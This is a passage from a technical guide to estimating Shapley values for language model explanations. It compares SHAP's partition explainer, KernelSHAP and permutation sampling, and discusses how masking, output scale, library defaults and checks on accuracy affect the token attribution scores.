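| Exact Shapley values | good, very, film, not | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 |
| `fixed_context=1` | very, film, good, not | 0, -1, -1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 |

The deletion test ranks the exact Shapley values last, behind the shortcut. Under the shortcut, removing "very" leaves "not good film" and lowers the output to -1, whereas deleting words in order of their exact Shapley values never changes the output. The shortcut also scores better if the tie is broken the other way, but by a smaller margin. The insertion test ranks the exact values above the shortcut.

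One reason is that each curve uses very few coalitions. It follows a single order, set by the ranking being tested, and so covers only n + 1 of the $2^n$ coalitions, whereas the Shapley value averages over every order. A deletion curve that ends after 20% of the tokens also includes only nearly complete texts, but the Shapley value gives nearly empty texts just as much weight. Stopping early therefore favours C-LIME and leave-one-out, which keep most of the text visible when computing scores. They estimate something close to what the test measures, so their good results in the MExGen comparison are not evidence that they approximate Shapley values better than the partition explainer does.

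The tests also depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. KernelSHAP's estimate from four pairs ranks the four words in the same order as the exact values, so its curves are identical, even though it gives "film" a score of -0.125. Multiplying every positive score by ten would not change the curves either. The tests therefore cannot confirm that one word contributed twice as much as another.

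Deletion tests can still reveal very noisy estimates when all the methods estimate the same quantity. Yang and colleagues masked the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. With 200 samples, KernelSHAP did worse than with 2,000 or 8,000, and worse than permutation sampling with 25 orders, which fits the stability results.

Some indirect tests are even less sensitive. Another of their experiments used token scores as extra information for adapting a classifier to a new dataset. Accuracy was 67.4% with KernelSHAP's scores and 67.3% when every token had the same score, so this task could hardly have distinguished a good estimator from a bad one.

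SHAP's example notebook, *Text Data Explanation Benchmarking*, runs both "keep" tests on 20 texts with a BERT model that classifies emotions. It tests only the partition explainer, which took about half a minute per text in that run. The notebook is a useful template for running the tests, but it doesn't compare the partition explainer with another estimator or with exact scores.

### The comparison that is missing

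No published test appears to compare the partition explainer, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling against exact values on the same language model with equal budgets. The nearest work on generated text, *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025), compares permutation sampling, a truncated version of it and KernelSHAP on summaries of product reviews. It leaves out the partition explainer and scores whole reviews rather than tokens. Each summary draws on eight reviews, which have only 256 coalitions, so estimating their scores is much easier than scoring the tokens of even a short sentence.

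The missing test would not be hard to run, because the DistilBERT data that Rundel and colleagues used come from shapiq's benchmark collection, which already includes the model outputs needed to compute exact Shapley values. On a balanced tree of 14 tokens, the partition explainer would finish after about 130 evaluations. Its error would then stay constant, while the errors of the kernel and permutation estimators would keep shrinking with more evaluations.

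The most useful result of such a test would be the size of that constant error on real text. In "not very good film", the completed partition run has a squared error of 1.9% on the scale used above. An error of that size on the DistilBERT texts would make the partition explainer more accurate than both unpaired KernelSHAP and permutation sampling at 256 evaluations, but less accurate than both at 2,048. However, the example was constructed, and its three-word interaction was included to make the estimators differ.

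## How masked text affects each estimator

The exact Shapley values in the DistilBERT benchmark are exact only for the mask the benchmark used. The mask matters because nearly every evaluation runs the model on text that nobody would write, and the three estimators alter the text in different ways.

### The masks each estimator produces

Take the 12-word sentence "The plot was thin but the two leads made it worth watching", with one token per word. Suppose the partition tree splits it into halves, then threes, then one word and a pair. With □ for a hidden word, typical masks look like this:

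| Estimator | Masked text |
|---|---|
| Partition explainer, first split | The plot was thin but the □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| Partition explainer, second level | The plot was □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| KernelSHAP | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ leads □ □ □ □ |
| KernelSHAP, the complement | The plot was thin but the two □ made it worth watching |
| Permutation sampling, halfway | □ plot □ thin □ the □ □ made it □ watching |

The partition explainer hides whole stretches of text first and reaches single words only at the bottom of the tree. Even then, it never partly hides both halves of the sentence in the same mask. KernelSHAP's weights favour masks with very few words visible or very few hidden, while a permutation pass uses masks of every size. The next table compares all the masks for this sentence except the blank and full texts, assuming that KernelSHAP draws its masks at random.

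| | Partition, completed run | KernelSHAP | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks with at most two words visible or at most two hidden | 45% | 56% | 36% |
| Average switches between visible and hidden, reading left to right | 2.2 | 3.6 | 4.3 |

Masks with fewer switches between kept and hidden words leave more phrases intact. The ten partition masks that split the sentence and its two halves average 1.4 switches, so they resemble ordinary text with a passage missing. On a long text with the default limit, the explainer mostly evaluates masks like these. KernelSHAP's masks that keep nearly every word are also close to real text, but each is paired with a complement that keeps only a word or two and replaces the rest with placeholders.

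Texts with about half their tokens masked in scattered places still affect KernelSHAP's scores. KernelSHAP mostly samples texts with very few or nearly all tokens masked, but each half-masked text it does sample gets more weight in the regression. The partition explainer avoids most half-masked texts of this kind, however many model evaluations it runs.

### What unfamiliar text does to the output

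A model's output can change in response to the masking itself as well as to the missing words. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) introduced the term missingness bias for this effect, which it studied in images. Blacking out irrelevant parts of an image pushed predictions towards unrelated classes, and the resulting LIME explanations were indistinguishable from random ones.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested language models too. They measured the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between how often the model predicts each class on masked inputs and on clean ones, which is zero when the frequencies match. The bias depends strongly on how much of the input is hidden. Fine-tuning on masked inputs reduced the divergence to 0.0007 for brain scans, but after the same fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B still had divergences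 of 0.17 and 0.15 on two sets of medical exam questions.

Such a bias affects the estimators differently. Suppose that any placeholder lowers the output by 1, whatever else is in the text. Only the full text avoids this drop, so the bias acts as an interaction among all the tokens. The Shapley value splits it equally, adding 1/12 to each score in the 12-word sentence and leaving the ranking unchanged. The partition tree adds 1/8 to the score of each word that it splits off alone and 1/16 to that of each word in a pair, so the bias alone makes some words look more important than others.

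In practice, the bias also depends on which words remain. *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记* prints DistilBERT's output probabilities for each masked version of the film sentence. The log-odds here are calculated from those probabilities.

| Text given to the model | Probability of "positive" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| What a great movie! if you have no taste. | 0.9998 | 8.78 |
| What a great movie □ if you have no taste. | 0.9998 | 8.50 |
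| What a □ □! if you have no taste. | 0.589 | 0.36 |
| What a □ □ □ if you have no taste. | 0.057 | -2.82 |
| □ □ □ □! if you have no taste. | 0.043 | -3.11 |
| □ □ □ □ □ if you have no taste. | 0.046 | -3.03 |
| Every word hidden | 0.334 | -0.69 |

The exclamation mark adds 0.27 to the log-odds of the complete sentence, but 3.18 when "great movie" is hidden. It has almost no effect when the rest of its clause is hidden. The large effect may arise because the model has learned that reviewers often use "What a … !" for praise, or it may be an accident of unfamiliar input. The exclamation mark's score includes this effect in both cases. The blank text isn't neutral either, since the model gives it a 67% probability of being negative.

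Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that takes little compute and leaves the model itself unchanged. It learns a linear adjustment of the model's raw class scores so that predictions on masked inputs match those on unmasked ones. Learning a separate adjustment for each fraction of masked features works better than using a single one. MCal improved SHAP and LIME explanations, but this was tested only on brain scans. The explanations also describe the adjusted model, whose output on the full text may differ slightly from the original's.

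### Ways to hide a word

A mask token is the natural choice for BERT-style models, which learn during pretraining to fill in masked words. Padding tokens are riskier. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that a padding token's embedding (the vector that represents it inside the model) is untrained and could lie close to a real word's by chance. Measurements in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) fit this concern. The model's output was 0.07 on a text of 100 mask tokens and 1.12 on a text of 100 padding tokens. Because the model's output on the full text is the same with either token, the sum of the Shapley values would differ by 1.05.

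Deletion adds no foreign tokens, but it moves every later word and can create false statements. *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models* (Burton and Al Moubayed, 2023) converts a film record to text, and hiding one group from SHAP's tree changed the film's running time from 98 minutes to 8. *TabSHAP* (2026) avoids this by deleting each field's name and value together. In ordinary prose, keeping the fragments of a number or name in one group gives the same protection.

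Another option is to keep the token in place and stop the model from attending to it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does this because it preserves positions and avoids retokenizing the text. The method requires access to the model's attention mask, which a text-only interface doesn't provide.

Replacement text can keep a sentence fluent. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) masks features in a sentence about Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, FL, by replacing them with "Sarah", "doctor" and "Seattle, WA". The score of "Palm Coast" then measures its effect compared with "Seattle", rather than the effect of naming any city. If the city and state are separate features, some coalitions also contain mismatches such as "Seattle, FL". Captum can sample from several replacements, which makes the scores less dependent on one comparison, but averaging over ten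 replacements takes ten model runs per coalition.

### Collapsed masks and models without a mask token

SHAP's text masker has a `collapse_mask_token` option that replaces a run of hidden tokens with a single placeholder. Each pair of neighbouring hidden tokens shortens the text by one unit. If the first six words of the 12-word sentence are hidden, seven units remain and "two" moves from seventh place to second. The average masked text has 7.6 units for the partition explainer, 8.3 for KernelSHAP and 8.7 for permutation sampling. Collapsing therefore alters the partition explainer's inputs most, because that explainer hides neighbouring tokens together.

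The length of the masked text can greatly affect a model's output. In the measurements from *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, the output was 1.36 for a single mask token and 0.07 for 100 of them. Collapsing a fully hidden text of 100 tokens into one mask token would therefore move that model's starting point by 1.29. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing bias in language models' reasoning, instead replaces a phrase of k tokens with k placeholders, so that everything after it keeps its position.

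Most decoder-only models have no mask token, so SHAP's masker uses an ellipsis instead. SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation* uses one for GPT-2 and collapses consecutive masked tokens into a single ellipsis. An ellipsis is ordinary punctuation, and one is more natural than a dozen in a row, but it also carries meaning because writers use it for hesitation as well as omission.

Researchers disagree about whether a special token is a good substitute for removed words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words in prompts with a mask token and considers the result free of out-of-distribution artefacts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that autoregressive models, which predict each token from those before it, never learn to treat padding or a zero embedding as missing information. The second position is more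 convincing, because a token can represent missing text only if the model has learned to interpret it that way.

Training a model to fill in masked tokens doesn't make masks neutral. Diffusion language models are trained this way, but when *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) added 50 extra masks to their inputs, their predictions were markedly more sensitive to the masks than to the real words.

### Measured effects of changing the mask

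Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then counted how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. A rate of 50% is what chance would produce. These are some of the results for rankings based on the models' attention weights:

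| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, long film reviews (IMDB) | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 77.3% | 77.5% |

In the first row, the result changes from strong evidence for the explanation to worse than chance, although the model and the explanation are the same. Most differences were much smaller. Across seven models and four tasks, switching the method moved 5 of 28 results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. The median gap on short texts was 1.7 percentage points. On long reviews, replacement usually gave the higher rate, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves so little text.

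In a smaller test on GPT-2, the rate was 59.8% with deletion, 12.9% with an unknown-word token and 13.4% with padding. This is a good reason to check the outputs before using either token with a decoder-only model. The experiments scored attention and gradient explanations, so they don't measure the change in Shapley values directly. But each shortened text is a coalition, and a mask that changes which coalitions have high outputs will generally change the Shapley values too.

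Burton and Al Moubayed came closer to measuring the effect directly. They computed SHAP values for the same text models and records with two maskers, SHAP's own and one that replaces absent table fields with values from other records. The two rankings of the fields had an average Kendall correlation of 0.46, meaning about 73% of pairs of fields were in the same order. Switching between language models such as BERT and DistilBERT changed the rankings less, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75. The second masker also keeps each field whole in the tree, so the mask accounts for only part of the difference.

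Some conclusions hold when the mask changes. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) repeated a deletion test with padding tokens instead of zero embeddings, and its methods kept their ranking against the alternatives on LLaMA and Qwen. But the ranking averages over many texts, so it can stay the same while the scores of individual words change. The paper also avoids using start and end markers as placeholders because they can attract attention regardless of content. Qwen uses the same token for padding and for the end of a text, so padding doesn't avoid this problem in Qwen.

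For BERT-style models, older evidence supports the mask token and attention masking, which preserved the classifiers' accuracy best in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). Accuracy was up to 10.45 percentage points lower with zero embeddings than with the mask token for BERT on film reviews, and up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with attention masking for RoBERTa.

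These differences come from the choice of mask, not from estimation error. More model evaluations narrow the error bars around the Shapley values for the chosen mask, so two precise runs with different masks can disagree by far more than their error bars. A user can detect this disagreement only by changing the mask. By linearity, the gap between the two sets of Shapley values equals the Shapley values of the difference between the model's outputs under the two masks.

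### Probability, log-odds or log probability

The output scale also changes the value function. Suppose three words each add 2 to the log-odds of "positive", starting from 0. There are no interactions on that scale. The probability rises from 0.5 to 0.881, 0.982 and 0.998 as the words appear, so each adds less than the one before. This flattening creates interactions of every order, including a three-word term, where the partition explainer and the Shapley value part ways. If the tree splits off one word and leaves the other two as a pair, the scores are:

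| Scale | Three-word term | Shapley value of each word | Partition: word alone | Partition: each word in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.194 | 0.166 | 0.198 | 0.150 |
| Log probability | 0.364 | 0.230 | 0.291 | 0.200 |

The words are interchangeable, but on the probability scale the partition explainer scores one of them about a third higher than the others. A larger budget doesn't remove this difference.

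The film sentence shows the same tendency on a real model. When its two clauses are the units, the interaction between them equals 28% of the total change in log-odds and 43% of the total change in probability.

SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* notebook recommends converting probabilities to log-odds. The conversion helps because it usually leaves fewer interactions to divide among the tokens. The notebook's stated reason is that the SHAP values will then add up correctly to the output, but they do that on any scale.

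SHAP can explain a text model in probabilities or log-odds, depending on how the model is wrapped. The `TransformersPipeline` wrapper has `rescale_to_logits=False` by default, so a model wrapped by hand is explained in probabilities. The CSDN walk-through passed the pipeline straight to `shap.Explainer`, and SHAP converted the outputs to log-odds automatically. Users can check the scale by looking at the base value, since a negative number can't be a probability.

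When the model is nearly certain, a tiny change in probability can produce a much larger change in log-odds. Hiding the second clause of the film sentence lowers the probability by only 0.00006 but the log-odds by 0.33. A reader who cares about the model's decision may not want to credit words for so small a change in probability.

For generated text, the log probability of a fixed answer behaves like log-odds while the answer is unlikely, then levels off as the probability approaches 1. It therefore suits answers the model would rarely give without the prompt, but log-odds are safer when the blank prompt already makes the answer fairly likely, as with yes-or-no questions. In the table above, where the starting probability is 0.5, the three-word term is even larger for the log probability than for the probability, both in absolute size and as a share of the total change.

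If the model generates a new random answer for every evaluation, a token with no effect can get a non-zero score by chance. *llmSHAP* (2025) proves that symmetry and the dummy property hold again if the program stores one answer per coalition and reuses it. The stored answers then become part of the value function, so a second run that draws new answers can give different Shapley values even if both runs evaluate every coalition.

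## Choosing an estimator and checking its output

The user should first decide which pieces of the text should receive credit. The mask and the output scale come next, before the choice of estimator, because they define the quantity to estimate.

### Selection procedure

1. Decide whether phrases or single tokens should receive credit. A reader who wants to know which paragraph a summary relied on needs paragraph scores, while someone testing how a classifier handles negation needs token scores.
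2. Count the units. A phrase that every coalition shows or hides as a whole is one unit, however many tokens it has. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* does this with "Palm Coast", which, as *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out, is three tokens.
3. Fix the output and the mask. For a generated answer, keep the original answer and score its log probability. Set the placeholder and the collapsing of hidden runs explicitly, because SHAP's text masker otherwise picks both automatically.
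4. Set the budget. Twenty evaluations per unit is a reasonable start and equals ten forward-and-reverse permutation passes. Repeated runs multiply this figure, so leave room for them.
5. Pick the estimator.

With 16 units or fewer, exact calculation is often feasible, so no estimator is needed. A 20-token sentence divided into six phrases has only 64 coalitions. For more units, a regression estimator with paired samples is the best-supported choice when all tokens should be treated equally. Permutation sampling is preferable when the user wants simple error bars or reliable totals for parts of the text that barely interact. The partition explainer is suitable when the user can justify grouping the text into a particular tree and can run enough model evaluations to process the whole tree.

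| Text | Credit to phrases or passages | Credit to single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20-token sentence | Six phrases, exact Shapley values: 64 evaluations | KernelSHAP with pairs and no feature limit, or Leverage SHAP: 2,000 |
| 150-token review | Ten sentences, exact Shapley values: 1,024; or 25 phrases, completed partition run: 460 | Leverage SHAP, or ten permutation passes without a tree: 3,000 |
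| 3,000-token prompt with a fixed answer | 20 passages, then the sentences of the top three; Leverage SHAP or permutation sampling: 400 + 700 | Only the words of the two best sentences: 1,660 more |

The figures are for one run, and the partition figure assumes a balanced tree. In the last row, the second round has 35 units: 17 whole passages and 18 sentences, six from each divided passage. Splitting two of those sentences into 25 words each gives 83 units for the third round. Each round defines a different game, so the final explanation should use scores from only one round. Scoring all 3,000 tokens is rarely worthwhile, since a single permutation pass would take 6,000 evaluations.

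### Which algorithm SHAP runs

`shap.Explainer` selects an algorithm unless the user names one. The rules in SHAP's *_explainer.py*, in an older copy of the source code, first look for a method specific to linear, tree-based or additive models. For any other model, the choice depends on the masker:

| Masker | Algorithm selected |
|---|---|
| Text masker or tokenizer | Partition explainer |
| Table of background data, up to 10 features | Exact |
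| The same, more than 10 features | Permutation |
| Background data with a tree, up to 32 features | Exact |
| The same, more than 32 features | Permutation |

Published "SHAP values" for a text are often Owen values from the partition explainer, and many of them come from runs that stopped early. SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* also uses the partition explainer for generated summaries. The `SHAPExplainer` class in ferret, a Python library for explaining transformer models, runs the partition explainer by default and explains probabilities instead of log-odds. Printing `type(explainer).__name__` shows which algorithm SHAP chose. The SHAP documentation for `shap.Explainer` does not list KernelSHAP as an option, so users have to call `KernelExplainer` directly.

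The permutation explainer doesn't always compute ordinary Shapley values either. In SHAP's example notebook *Permutation explainer*, the same class computes Shapley values with a plain masker and Owen values with a masker that has a tree. SHAP's text masker has a tree, so its permutation scores should also be Owen values. The library has a function for this that, according to its documentation, shuffles features in a way consistent with a given tree. The benchmarking code in *_explanation_error.py* applies that function even when the masker builds a new tree for each text.

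A user can confirm this for any installed version with a toy model that returns 1 if a text contains "red", "green" and "blue" and 0 otherwise. The test is to explain "red green blue" with about 100 permutation passes. Ordinary Shapley values are about 0.33 for each word. Under any binary tree, one word gets 0.5 and the other two get about 0.25 each.

If the partition and permutation explainers both use the text masker, a long permutation run approaches the same Owen values as a completed partition run. Agreement between them then confirms that both runs have enough evaluations, but it isn't evidence that the grouping makes no difference.

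### One wrapper for all three estimators

`KernelExplainer` needs background data, which SHAP's documentation describes as a table of replacement values for hidden features. A text has no such table. The usual solution is to represent the text as a row of ones, one per unit, and the blank text as a row of zeros. A short function turns each row back into masked text and runs the model:

```python
def f(rows):
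    texts = ["".join(u if shown else placeholder
                     for u, shown in zip(units, row)) for row in rows]
    return score(texts)          # one number per text

blank, full = np.zeros((1, n)), np.ones((1, n))

shap.PermutationExplainer(f, blank, seed=1)(full, max_evals=20 * (n + 1))
shap.KernelExplainer(f, blank).shap_values(
    full, nsamples=20 * n, l1_reg=f"num_features({n})")
shap.PartitionExplainer(
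    f, shap.maskers.Partition(blank, clustering=tree))(full, max_evals=limit)
```

Here `units` holds the pieces of text with their spaces, and `score` returns the chosen output. All three explainers use the same mask and value function. Only the last call uses a tree, so the first two estimate ordinary Shapley values. The `l1_reg` setting removes KernelSHAP's default limit of ten features.

The `tree` array has one row per merge and four columns: the two groups that merge, a distance, and the size of the new group. In the older source code of SHAP's partition explainer, a negative distance prevents a group from splitting. A user can set one to keep an idiom whole, but should then report a single score for the idiom, because the explainer still divides the idiom's credit equally among its words.

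Captum provides ready-made versions of KernelSHAP and permutation sampling for PyTorch models. Despite its similar name, Captum's *Feature Permutation* doesn't estimate Shapley values. It shuffles feature values between the examples in a batch and can't explain one text on its own.

### Settings that fail quietly

The permutation explainer needs at least one complete pass. A third-party copy of its interface, published by Tessl, lists a default limit of 500 evaluations. That is enough for 11 or 12 passes on a 20-token sentence, but only one on a 150-token review and none on a text of 250 tokens or more. Users can't estimate the error from a single pass, so they should set `max_evals` themselves, as in the code above.

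Some arguments have no effect and raise no error. In the older source code, `shap.Explainer` passes its `seed` only to the permutation explainer, and does not pass it at all if the model is a Hugging Face pipeline. ferret sets a seed of 42 for its partition runs, which has no effect. Users can avoid the problem by calling `PermutationExplainer` directly with a seed.

The argument `partition_tree` is riskier. The documentation for SHAP's partition explainer describes it, but the function's signature doesn't include it. The older code accepts it as an extra setting and then ignores it, so the tree has to come from the masker. Someone who uses this argument to compare two trees runs the same tree twice and may conclude that the grouping doesn't matter.

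The Exact explainer also returns Owen values when the masker has a tree, and it may not run with the text masker. The older code in SHAP's `_exact.py` requires a finished tree, but the text masker supplies a function that builds one, so combining the two should raise an error. The wrapper avoids both problems.

### What each check detects

| Check | Detects | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat with new seeds | Sampling noise | Errors that every run shares |
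| Double the budget | Early stopping | Unsplit groups whose words cancel |
| Change the tree | Dependence on grouping | Effects common to all the trees tried |
| Compare with exact values on short texts | Estimation error and wrong settings | Problems that appear only on long texts |
| Look for neighbouring tokens with identical scores | Unsplit groups | Groups split in only some contexts |

For the first check, five runs are enough for a rough standard deviation of each token's score. The final explanation should use the average of the runs, which is more accurate than any one of them. With permutation sampling, this check can be done without extra evaluations, because five runs of two passes use as many as one run of ten and their average is just as accurate. KernelSHAP needs five full runs, because splitting one run's evaluations among five leaves each regression with too few samples and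 makes the result less accurate. If KernelSHAP scores don't change at all between seeds, the user should suspect that the new seed had no effect.

In R, the *permshap* function in the kernelshap package automatically reports standard errors and whether the estimate converged. It also draws feature orders in balanced sets, with each feature coming first once per set.

Doubling the budget matters most for the partition explainer. If the scores change noticeably, the first run stopped too early, but stable scores don't prove that it finished, because the tree may still contain unsplit groups of words with opposite effects. The attribute `last_eval_count` is a more reliable check. In the older source code, it leaves out the blank and full texts, so a run that used up the default limit of 500 shows 498, and a lower count means the run finished. The attribute covers only the most recent text, so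 someone explaining a batch has to read it after each text. A 150-token review needs more than 15,000 evaluations to finish, so merging tokens into phrases is more practical than repeated doubling.

The tree check requires completed runs; otherwise it mixes the effects of grouping and early stopping. Trees that join only neighbouring words all give too small a share to the middle word of a three-word interaction, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a permutation run, which uses no tree.

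The most direct test of an estimator's accuracy is to compare its output with exact Shapley values. Computing exact values for thirty 12-token texts takes 122,880 model evaluations, and the Exact explainer's default limit of 100,000 evaluations per text allows up to 16 tokens. The user then runs the estimator on the same texts with the planned number of evaluations per token and divides its squared error by the sum of the squared exact values, as in the DistilBERT benchmark.

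The result will be somewhat optimistic for long texts, because 20 evaluations per token cover a much smaller share of their coalitions. A 12-token text uses 240 evaluations, about 6% of its coalitions, but for 150 tokens the share is practically zero.

A second test uses the long text itself. For a 150-token review, one can merge the tokens into 12 phrases, compute the phrases' exact Shapley values with 4,096 evaluations, and compare each value with the sum of the estimated Shapley values of that phrase's tokens. The two would agree exactly if the estimates were exact and no interaction involved more than two tokens. A large gap means either that the estimates are poor or that higher-order interactions are strong, and rerunning the estimator with different seeds helps to distinguish these cases.

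Identical scores for neighbouring tokens can indicate shared credit, but rounding can make different scores look the same, so the user should compare all the digits. The explainer's `hierarchical_values` are more precise because they show shared credit as non-zero group entries. For n tokens, the array has 2n − 1 entries, with the n tokens first and then the groups. After the first split of "not very good film", all four token entries are 0 and the entries for the two pairs are -1 and 1, because the explainer hasn't measured any single words yet. Zeros in the group entries don't prove that a run finished, since a group whose words cancel out also has a zero entry, so the user should check `last_eval_count` too.

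SHAP's own benchmark cannot replace these checks. The code in `_explanation_error.py` adds up the scores of the visible tokens in many masked texts and compares each sum with the model's output. Interactions between tokens make the two differ even when the scores are exact. If all orders are equally likely, the exact Shapley values of "not very good film" have an error of 0.62, the completed partition run 0.63, and the run stopped after one split 0.80. The benchmark therefore detects the stopped run but barely distinguishes the completed run from the exact values. Because of a bug, the older code calculates the final figure from the last text alone, so users should test one text at a time.

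### Why correct sums and repeatable scores prove little

All three estimators produce scores with the correct sum at any budget large enough to run them. KernelSHAP imposes the sum as a constraint, the partition explainer divides fixed group totals, and the intermediate outputs in a permutation pass cancel.

The sum is only one equation for n unknown scores, so a correct sum does not show that the individual scores are accurate. In a 150-token review, 149 scores could take any values and the last could still make the total correct. A wrong sum usually indicates a programming error, such as mixing probabilities with log-odds or dropping some tokens.

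Repeatability has a similar limit. The average squared error of an estimate has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\big]=\text{variance}+\text{bias}^2$$

Rerunning an estimator measures only its variance. Permutation sampling without a tree has no bias, so its spread across seeds describes its whole error. With a deterministic model, the partition explainer has almost no variance, so nearly all its error relative to the Shapley values is bias, which reruns don't reveal. A user who picks the estimator with the most stable output would therefore choose the partition explainer, even if it had stopped after one split.

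### What to report

A report should give enough detail for another person to repeat the explanation and judge its error:

- Estimator: the explainer class, and whether it followed a tree and so estimated Owen or Shapley values.
- Version: the library and its version number. According to SHAP's release notes, version 0.45.0 fixed text masking for certain tokenizers, 0.47.0 fixed logit errors in `KernelExplainer`, and 0.52.0 corrected the budget calculation in `PermutationExplainer.shap_values()`.
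- Budget: the number of evaluations per text, since "samples" and "permutations" mean different amounts of work. For partition runs, add the share of texts on which the run finished.
- Units and tree: how the text was divided, and the source of any grouping.
- Mask: the placeholder or replacement text, and whether runs of hidden tokens collapse into one.
- Output: the class or fixed answer, the scale, and the output for the blank text.
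- Spread across runs: the number of seeds and the standard deviation of the scores. For the partition explainer, give the change under a second tree instead.

Most of this fits in a short statement. The following example uses an invented figure for the spread: "We estimated Shapley values for single tokens with SHAP 0.52.0's `PermutationExplainer`, without a tree. We used ten forward-and-reverse passes, or about 3,000 evaluations per review. We replaced each hidden token with one mask token and explained the log-odds of the positive class, which were -0.7 for the blank text. Across five seeds, the typical standard deviation of a token's score was 4% of the largest score."
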